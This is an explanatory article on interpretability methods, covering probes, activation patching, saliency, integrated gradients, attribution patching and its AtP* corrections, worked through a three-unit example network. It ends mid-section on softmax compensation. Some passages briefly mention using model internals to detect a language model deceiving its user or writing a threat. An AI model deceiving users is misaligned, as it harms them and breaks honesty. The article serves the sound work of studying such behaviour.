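# Gradient-based and activation-based explanations of model internals, and when they disagree

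## What gradients, activations and interventions each measure

Gradient-based and activation-based explanations are two families of methods in interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Gradient-based methods estimate how much a network's output would change if some internal value changed. Activation-based methods describe what information the internal values carry. Researchers often apply both to the same model, but the two do not always pick out the same parts of it. This disagreement matters when someone uses a model's internals as evidence of its intent, meaning a goal or plan inside the model that helps to produce its behaviour.

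### Inside a language model

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual picture, in which each token position has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the components have added so far.

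An activation is the value, or vector of values, that a part of the network takes on a given input. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and another function turns these into probabilities. To study a behaviour, researchers reduce the output to one number, commonly the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this difference to a probability because components add to logits more or less directly. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

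A gradient is the rate at which one output number changes as an internal value changes slightly. After the network runs forward, backpropagation computes gradients by working back from the output one layer at a time, multiplying the local rates together by the chain rule. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every internal value. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the network's weights, but interpretability researchers keep the weights fixed and take gradients with respect to activations.

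Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also train sparse dictionaries, usually sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These express an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much longer list. Each direction, together with its coefficient on a given input, is called a feature.

### Three questions and a misleading name

Researchers can find out three things about an internal value: what information it contains, how sensitive the output is to it, and how the output changes when they change the value.

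Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a concept from activations, help show what information the activations contain, as do sparse dictionaries. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in those activations. To find out what an actual change does, a researcher has to intervene by making the change and running the rest of the network again.

The standard intervention is activation patching. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation with the saved value, lets the later layers recompute, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows where the landmark matters. Ablation is less precise because it sets the activation to zero or to its average.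 An activation in the Colosseum prompt may carry the fact that the text is English, that it makes a factual statement, and which landmark it is about, and ablation disturbs all three. Patching between well-chosen prompts changes the landmark and keeps the rest the same.

Activation patching is an intervention. It replaces activations rather than describing what they contain, so despite its name it is neither an activation-based nor a gradient-based method. Attribution patching is a gradient-based method that estimates what activation patching would find for all components at once, without replacing any activations. Some papers call activation patching causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

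### A network with three units

A very small network is enough to pull the three questions apart. Let it have three units, a, b and c, and one output:

F = sigmoid(2a) + 0.5b

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, and is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. On this input, a = 4, b = 1 and c = 3. Unit c does not appear in the formula because it has no outgoing connections. Suppose c nevertheless tracks tense perfectly, taking the value 3 when the sentence is in the past tense and 0 otherwise, while a and b vary independently of tense.

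The sigmoid of 8 is about 0.9997, so F is about 1.4997. The gradient with respect to a is 2 × sigmoid(8) × (1 − sigmoid(8)), or about 0.0007. Setting a to zero lowers the first term to sigmoid(0), which is 0.5.

| Unit | Value | Gradient of F | Fall in F when the unit is set to zero | Probe for past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0.0007 | 0.4997 | chance |
| b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | chance |
| c | 3 | 0 | 0 | perfect |

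To two decimal places, the gradient ranks b first, with a and c tied at nothing. Ablation ranks a and b level at the top and c last. The probe ranks c first and the other two nowhere. (With all the decimals, b beats a by 0.0003 under ablation, so the strict order is b, a, c both times. But a researcher who kept only the units that mattered would discard a on the gradient's evidence and keep it on the ablation's.)

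All three measurements are correct. Raising a from 4 to 4.1 changes F by only about 0.00006, while setting a to zero reduces the output by a third because the change crosses the steep part of the curve. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that gradients are inherently local, even when averaged over many inputs. The probe correctly detects that c contains information about tense. The three columns contradict each other only if someone reads them all as measures of a single quantity, importance. The same disagreement occurs in real models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked one set of SAE features by alignment with a probe and again by gradient, and the two lists overlapped only in part.

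### Information that is present and information that is used

Trained networks contain things like unit c. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some encoders, they kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe trained to tell past from present scored 82.8% on one type of encoder trained this way, and 82.9% on the same type trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would score 50%. Much of the tense information had come from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, tense probes on ordinary encoders scored between 60% and 63%, still above chance. These were small models that predate the present generation, but the result doesn't seem to depend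 on anything peculiar to them.

The task in that experiment did not require the information, but *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the task did require it and the model still answered wrongly. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, prompts that assigned values to two keys, followed by filler text and a question about the first key's value. They then trained a linear probe on the final-layer residual stream from trials where the model gave a wrong value. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The right value could therefore often be decoded from the last vector before the logits, even though the logits favoured a different answer.

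Information is present if a probe can recover it from the activations, and used if the output depends on it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction as well established, and in principle it is. A high probe score alone can't show what drives the model, but it is easy to misread that way in practice.

### Interventions as the reference

That further evidence usually comes from an intervention, which changes the value of a and recomputes F. This shows what F would be with the new value, without approximating the layers in between. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, define a component's effect as the output with that component patched minus the output of the clean run, and score gradient estimates by their distance from it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call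 measured intervention effects the ground truth against which to check attribution scores. That description is fair for checking an estimate of a particular intervention, but too strong if it suggests that each component has one true importance which the intervention reveals, as the following problems show.

The most obvious problem with exhaustive patching is the amount of compute it needs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that this compute grows in proportion to the number of components, and every prompt needs its own set of runs. Patching each neuron in a layer of 20,000 on a test set of 1,000 prompts takes 20 million runs. The gradient estimate needs one backward pass per prompt.

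The result of an intervention also depends on the replacement value. Zero is the common default, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. In the small network, suppose that unit a averages 3 over the whole dataset. Replacing its value of 4 with that average lowers F by about 0.002, replacing it with zero lowers F by 0.4997, and replacing it with −4 lowers F by 0.9993. All three are correct results of exact interventions on the same unit and the same input, but the first would have led a researcher to dismiss unit a, just as the gradient did.

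Replacing an activation deletes the information it carried, which is the effect researchers want to measure. Li and Janson point out that it can also insert false information, causing later layers to treat the input as a different one or putting them in a state that never came up in training. They call this spoofing. Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage. Any constant removes all information about the input, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this argument, spoofing caused most of the damage measured with zero ablation.

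The choice of ablation also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one produced by patching in activations from a similar sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that random noise, another popular replacement, can push the model outside its training distribution and give illusory results. Patching from a similar prompt is probably the best of these options where such a prompt exists, but it reveals only what differs between the two prompts. If one sentence is about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden, the patch will find components that handle which leader it is but miss those that determine that the answer should be a country.

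### When other components compensate

A component can also matter and still show little or no effect, because something else does the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a logic gate in which component C fires if either A or B does. Corrupting only A or only B in a clean run changes nothing, because the other still works, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. If C needs both A and B, corrupting either one stops the behaviour, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Restoring a component therefore tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary.

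Language models seem to contain many such arrangements. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the ablated layer's contribution. If unit a had a backup that strong, zeroing a would lower F by about 0.15 instead of 0.50. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads, across several models and on ordinary text, and described it as imperfect and noisy.

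Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the apparent spare parts that switch on after damage are an artefact of ablation. They gave four open models true and false versions of the same statements, found the one or two neurons per model that carried more than half of the verdict, and varied the signal in those neurons by degrees. They define the dose as λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two versions, and Δ is the difference between them. At λ = 1 the true/false signal is unchanged, at 0 it is gone, and at −1 it is flipped. Zero ablation sets v to 0, which gives a dose of 2m/Δ. This value varies between pairs of sentences, so the researcher has no control over the dose.

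Ahmad and colleagues found that downstream contributions changed roughly linearly as the main signal weakened, whereas a backup component that switches on should contribute nothing until the signal is weak enough, and then rise. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had contributions that changed steadily with signal strength, and 52 of those opposed the main signal, less and less as it faded. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On this view, the compensating components already oppose the main signal in the undamaged model, and ablation only removes what they were opposing. The evidence comes mainly from one task with one-word answers, and the directions were ones whose effect on the vocabulary was easy to interpret, so the finding may not cover every case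 of backup.

On either account, an ablation measures both a component's contribution and how later components respond to the ablation, so a small effect is weak evidence that the component does nothing. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about erasing a concept from the activations: if the output stays the same, the model may still have been using the information, because a second copy or another route could have compensated for the loss. The formula rules this out for unit c, but real networks have no such formula, so a researcher who finds no effect has to look for other routes before concluding that the information is unused.

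## Gradient attribution from saliency to attribution patching

Gradients take much less compute than exact patching, so researchers have put a lot of work into turning them into estimates of importance. They first used most of these methods to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and later applied them to internal activations. The formulas also work for activations because the layers after an activation are a function that takes it as input.

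### Saliency and gradient times activation

The simplest method uses only the size of the gradient. For an activation xᵢ and an output F:

saliency = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to the pixels of photographs. They started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so a large weight marks an important pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradients. The method takes an image and a class, returns one number per pixel, and requires one forward and one backward pass. The resulting maps carried information about where objects were. Although their network was trained without boxes, they drew boxes from the maps and entered a 2013 competition for locating objects, with an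 error rate of 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%.

Saliency ignores whether the gradient is positive or negative, and it takes no account of how active the unit is. Multiplying the gradient by the activation brings in both:

gradient times activation = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

The product estimates how much F would fall if the activation went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant over that range. Computing it takes the same two passes. A unit with an activation of zero scores zero, however steep the function is at that point.

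### Integrated gradients

The assumption of a constant slope often fails. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods above give x no credit, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

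Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the gradient at many points between a baseline x′ and the actual input x, and averages the results:

integrated gradients = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

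We apply the methods to the three-unit network F = sigmoid(2a) + 0.5b, with a = 4, b = 1, c = 3 and a baseline of zero for all three units.

| Unit | Saliency | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Fall in F when the unit is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0007 | 0.0027 | 0.4997 | 0.4997 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5007 | 0.5027 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |

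Setting all three units to zero lowers the output from 1.4997 to 0.5, a change of 0.9997, and only integrated gradients accounts for all of it. Gradient times activation barely improves on saliency for unit a, because it multiplies the unit's activation of 4 by a gradient close to zero.

In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps replaces the integral, and too few steps make the result inaccurate. Five equal steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each, give unit a an attribution of only 0.30, while fifty give 0.48. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to 0.9997, but with five steps they add up to 0.80, which shows that more steps are needed.

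Integrated gradients matches ablation in the table only because a and b do not interact. Sundararajan and colleagues also consider min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Along the straight path x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁ and none to x₂. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be switched on, and give each input one half. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1, so ablation gives each input 1, for a total of 2. The three methods divide a joint effect differently, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one division to another is "somewhat subjective".

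They justify integrated gradients with axioms because they could not find an experiment that would separate an attribution method's faults from oddities of the model or the altered inputs. Besides completeness, they require that an input the function ignores score zero, that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, and that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks be the weighted sum of their attributions. Only methods that integrate gradients along some path always meet all of these conditions. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so they do not show that a researcher must accept the starting assumptions.

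Completeness can also fail when the method is applied inside the model. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe a version that averages the gradient at an internal component over blends of two inputs in varying proportions, then multiplies that average by the difference in the component's activation between the two inputs. The activation need not follow a straight line when the input does, so the scores within a layer need not add up to the change in output. Adding scores across layers can add further error because successive layers often pass on the same signal, which is then counted more than once.

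### Attribution patching and its version for edges

Attribution patching replaces the baseline with a second prompt. If x is an activation on the prompt under study and x* is the same activation on the other prompt, then:

attribution patching = (x* − x) · ∂F/∂x

For a vector, the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The score estimates how much F would change if the researcher patched x* into the first run. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) derives it by treating F as a linear function of the activation. The method uses one forward pass on each of the two prompts to record activations and one backward pass on the first to get gradients. Every component's score then follows by multiplication. The layer of 20,000 neurons and 1,000 prompts that needed 20 million patching runs now needs only 3,000 passes. Because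 the estimate is linear, it can be poor when the two activations are far apart.

The choice of output measure matters more for attribution patching than for real patching. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence, which is how far the new probabilities have moved from the original ones. Before any patch the divergence is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is also zero. Attribution patching then scores every component at zero, as Syed and colleagues note. The logit difference avoids this problem.

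Researchers who want to know how components work together need scores for the connections between them, which they call edges. A model with 150 components has more than 11,000 pairs in which one could feed another. Syed and colleagues score the edge from component u to a later component v as follows:

edge score = (u* − u) · ∂F/∂(input of v)

Here u and u* are the component's outputs on the two prompts. One backward pass is still enough, because the input of v is the sum of what earlier components have added to the residual stream. A small change in u's contribution to that sum has the same effect on F as an equal change in any other component's contribution, so all the edges into v share one gradient.

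Edge attribution patching ranks edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the highest. Syed and colleagues tested it on three tasks for which earlier researchers had already found the circuit, the part of the network responsible for the behaviour. They compared it with ACDC, which removes edges one by one and tests each removal with activation patching. The gradient ranking recovered the known circuit better on two of the tasks, and one version of ACDC did better on the third. The gradient method's better results are surprising because its score only approximates the effect that ACDC measures by patching. The known circuits may be part of the reason, since Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by hand are imperfect. They recommend running the gradient method first and then ACDC on the edges that remain.

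### What could change an output and what did

Suppose unit b in the small network had a value of 0 instead of 1. Its gradient would still be 0.5, so saliency would still rank it first, and b would be the best unit to increase to raise the output. But b would contribute nothing to the output on this input, and gradient times activation would give it a score of zero.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, draw this distinction for language models. A gradient identifies the features that could do most to produce a given completion, whether or not they are active, while an attribution identifies features that were both active on the prompt and influential. The difference matters a lot for questions about intent, because finding a direction that could push a model into deceiving its user is no evidence that the model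 was deceiving anyone when it wrote a particular answer.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI typically use a sparse autoencoder with two million features, too many to ablate one at a time. So they estimate each feature's effect from its direction d, its activation a at a given token, its average activation ā over a wide range of prompts, and the gradient g of the loss. The loss is lower when the model assigns the completion a higher probability.

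attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

A high score means that removing the feature's above-average activity would make the completion less probable. They average the scores over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the scores for a second completion of the same prompt that lacks the behaviour, which cancels much of what the two have in common. They then average the results over many such pairs. This reduces noise because a feature keeps its identity across inputs, unlike a pixel, whose scores can't be usefully averaged across different photographs. They suggest using completions the model wrote itself, since the aim is to find what caused them. In their steering tests, features chosen this way changed behaviour more often than features chosen by differences in activation.

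Even so, this score is a first-order estimate of what caused the completion. Unit a supplied half of the change in output, but gradient times activation gives it a score of 0.0027. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn about this case, where the gradient is taken on the plateau of a sigmoid, and suggest integrated gradients as one fix. With their baseline, a feature at its usual level scores zero, however much the model relies on it. This is useful for finding what set one completion apart, but it would hide a goal that was active on every prompt.

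None of these scores shows whether a unit carries information about what the network is predicting. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus a hum, a second records only the hum, and a network subtracts the second signal from the first. The second microphone gets a large gradient, though its signal alone contains no information about the voice. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values for assigning importance to suppressor variables. That criticism is fair if the user wants to learn about voices, but the gradient is right for a user who wants to know what the network relies on.

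### The choice of baseline

Every method here except saliency compares the actual activation with another value, which may simply be zero. For unit a, integrated gradients with baselines of 3, 0 and −4 gives the same results as actually replacing the activation with those values, and the three results are very different. Averaging the gradient removes the error of the linear estimate, but the researcher still has to choose the baseline.

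Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and for which the output is near zero. They use a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. No word has that vector, but they argue that training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words. An output near zero is not enough by itself, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" dropped to zero. Attributions measured against that photograph would partly reflect the microscope. A black baseline also has a drawback. Under the formula, a pixel that is already black scores zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline, even if the network relied on its darkness.

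For language models, Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution also list padding tokens, average word vectors and random text as baselines, and warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) compared two baselines on tabular and image data. Setting every feature to zero generally worked worse than setting each to its minimum, but they saw no way to know this in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

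Using pairs of prompts, such as the ones about the Colosseum and the Louvre, largely resolves this objection because the research question determines the baseline. But some research questions have no obvious second prompt. If a model has written a threat, it is unclear which prompt would lack whatever led to the threat, and the result will depend on which one the researcher chooses.

### The randomization tests

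In 2018 the main worry was the more basic one that some saliency maps might hardly depend on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests of this on image classifiers. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, from the last layer back to the first, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

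Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map whether the weights were trained or random. Adebayo and colleagues likened it to an edge detector, which outlines objects without any model. Gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after many layers were randomized, but their ranking of pixels by signed score lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Multiplying by the input makes the shape of the picture visible in the map even when the gradient is noise. The result is strong evidence against judging maps by eye, but much weaker evidence against integrated gradients as a set of signed numbers.

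Later work also weakened the case against guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had distorted the test. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and similar maps would then be correct. They built tasks in which each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one object, here the espresso, determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained and untrained networks differed clearly.

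*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients in tests that covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. The paper traced the conflict to two problems with the randomization test. Noisy maps get top scores, because two random maps look nothing alike. The test also assumes that randomizing the upper layers changes the network thoroughly, but strong activations from the intact lower layers tend to keep contributing strongly. In a network with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, the class scores after randomizing a layer remained correlated with the original scores. Transformers also have skip connections, which form the residual stream, so an accurate attribution might survive some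 randomization there too.

The test is still used, with changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs it but leaves out the image-similarity score that Binder and colleagues criticised. Passing shows that the scores depend on the weights, but it is only a minimum requirement because random noise can also pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it examined with unmodified backpropagation responds to random weights. Attribution patching also leaves backpropagation unmodified.

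One kind of test that alters the input keeps each word of a prompt with a probability equal to its attribution score, then measures how much of the original output survives. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method that assigns higher scores keeps more words and can look better for that reason alone. They rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the text. On Llama and Mistral models, no method was then consistently best at finding words sufficient to preserve the output.

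### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues raise a more general objection. They ask whether an attribution alone is enough to tell how the model would behave if a feature changed somewhat, for example whether raising the feature would raise the output. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete, as defined above, and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

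The main theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over an interval that extends beyond the neighbourhood in question, xⱼ ± δ, and the baseline has some probability of falling in the part of that interval outside the neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, the class must include every model that behaves that way there and continues outside it as a continuous function made of two linear pieces.

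Neural networks of moderate size, built from ReLU units, can satisfy the richness condition. The theorem then states that for any test based only on the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it reports nothing when the behaviour is absent. Each is defined for the least favourable model in the class. A coin toss achieves equality, so using the attribution is no better than guessing.

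The proof shows that any local behaviour can occur together with any attribution. For example, unit a's attribution of 0.4997 depends only on the heights of the curve at a = 0 and a = 4. A different curve could rise above its final height and fall back to the same value at a = 4. The attribution would be the same, but raising a slightly from 4 would lower the output. In the original network, raising a from 4 to 5 adds only 0.0003 to the output, which can't be inferred from the attribution.

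The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in simple functions and trained networks. For curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time under their chosen baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP stayed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and similar local methods did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but on images, where the features were single pixels, every method was close to chance.

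The theorem leaves many uses of attribution unaffected. Most attribution methods are correct for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient detects whether a feature matters with perfect sensitivity and specificity. Running the model repeatedly with altered inputs also works if there is a limit on how steep the function can be, though in their example ten features took about 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90%. The theorem also concerns behaviour near the actual input, and setting an activation to its baseline value moves outside that neighbourhood. Nor does the theorem apply to attribution patching, which isn't complete because its scores need not add up to the change in output, but attribution patching still has the errors of a linear estimate.

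Arora and colleagues avoid the theorem by learning a ranking of components, whose scores need not add up to a particular total. At each training step, their method keeps a random number of top-ranked components, partly or wholly replaces the activations of the others with those from a second input, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the output. The first update uses the same product as attribution patching, a gradient times a difference in activation. In expectation, a single step recovers a form of integrated gradients. The method scored 5.6 on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark measures how much of a behaviour survives when only the top-ranked components keep their own activations. The training steps let the method measure the effect of replacing many components together, which a single backward pass on the unaltered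 run cannot do.

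## Why a gradient can miss a component that matters

Attribution patching can give a high score to a component that does little, or a low score to one that does a lot. Kramár and colleagues worry mainly about the second error, which they call a false negative. Researchers can soon find components that were scored too high by patching the top-ranked ones one at a time. But to find an important component with a low score, they would have to patch all the rest too, which attribution patching was supposed to make unnecessary.

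Kramár and colleagues traced false negatives to saturation and cancellation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another cause, softmax compensation, which can cause even exact patching to miss a component.

### Saturated attention

An attention head works out how much to read from each position by comparing vectors. The current position has a query, every position it can read from has a key, and the dot product of the two is an attention score. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

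weight of position j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all positions

The head's output is the sum of the positions' value vectors, each multiplied by its position's weight. If a position has weight w, the slope of that weight with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 when w is 0.5 and close to zero when w is near 0 or 1. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) treats these near-zero slopes as a problem for training, and multiplies the softmax output by its input to strengthen the gradient.

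Suppose an attention head reads from two positions with scores of 8 and 0. The weight on the higher-scoring position is 0.9997, and its slope with respect to that score is 0.0003. Patching in the key from the second prompt at that position would lower the score from 8 to −2. The weight would drop to 0.12, so the head would read mostly from the other position. Attribution patching multiplies the slope by the change of −10 and predicts a drop of 0.003, which is about 260 times too small. When only one score varies, the softmax has the same shape as the sigmoid in the three-unit network, so the gradient understates the key's effect for the same reason it understates unit a's.

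Kramár and colleagues repair this by computing the softmax exactly and using a linear estimate only for what comes after it:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the queries, keys and attention weights.
2. To score a query, combine the second prompt's query with the original keys and compute the softmax again. To score a key, swap in that key alone and recompute the weights for every query that reads it.
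3. Subtract the original weights from the new ones, multiply the differences by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and add up the products.

With the correction, the change in weight in the example is the true −0.88. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

They tested it on Pythia-12B, an open model, with one prompt that gives Barcelona as the city and asks for the country, and a second prompt about Beijing. They patched every component to get the true ranking, then compared it with the estimated ranking. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys that changed the attention weights a lot when replaced, as expected from saturation. Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. The comparison used ranks, so it shows which components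 the method finds but not how accurate its effect sizes are.

### Effects that cancel

What a component adds to the residual stream can affect the logits directly and, through later layers, indirectly. Suppose that patching a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. Backpropagation combines both effects into one gradient. If nonlinear functions in later layers make the indirect estimate 11% too large in magnitude, it comes to −0.999, and the estimated total is 0.001, a hundredth of the true total.

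The repair, GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time:

1. Choose a layer and set to zero the gradient that flows back through its contribution to the residual stream. This is equivalent to holding that contribution at its original value.
2. Compute the attribution of every component with the altered gradient.
3. Repeat this for each of the model's L layers, add up the absolute values for each component, and divide by L − 1.

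GradDrop divides by L − 1 instead of L because one round blocks the component's own layer, which removes its direct effect. In the example, suppose the model has ten layers and the whole indirect effect passes through layer 7. Blocking layer 7 gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.001, so the score is 0.11. This is close to the true 0.10 only by chance, since a model with twenty layers would give 0.05. But both scores are far above 0.001, so the component is much more likely to be chosen for exact patching. GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

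Kramár and colleagues call the combination of both repairs AtP\*. To look for evidence of cancellation, they examined the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose ranking GradDrop corrected most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so indirect effects must have offset most of it. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation that hid it was between indirect routes, which this ratio can't detect.

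Cancellation depends heavily on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs leaves less for GradDrop to correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

Neither repair guarantees that the ranking includes every component that matters. A further check is to patch random subsets of the lower-ranked components and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking has missed. The check assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up, which is not true when components compensate for each other.

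### When attention shifts to another position

Edin and colleagues give the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing the score behind either 0.5 weight makes the softmax move that weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

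The gradient disappears as well. Let sⱼ be the weight of position j, aⱼ its score, and gⱼ the gradient of the output with respect to the weight. Then:

∂F/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Raising one score increases that position's weight and reduces the other weights by the same total amount. If the positions that hold most of the weight all have the same g, the gain and the loss cancel. The positions with a different g have almost no weight, so their terms are tiny.

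With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the output is 0.997. Lowering one of the high scores to −5 reduces the output by only 0.003, but lowering both reduces it by 0.983. The gradient with respect to each high score is 0.0017, so a linear estimate of the reduction from lowering both is 0.033, about a thirtieth of the true value.

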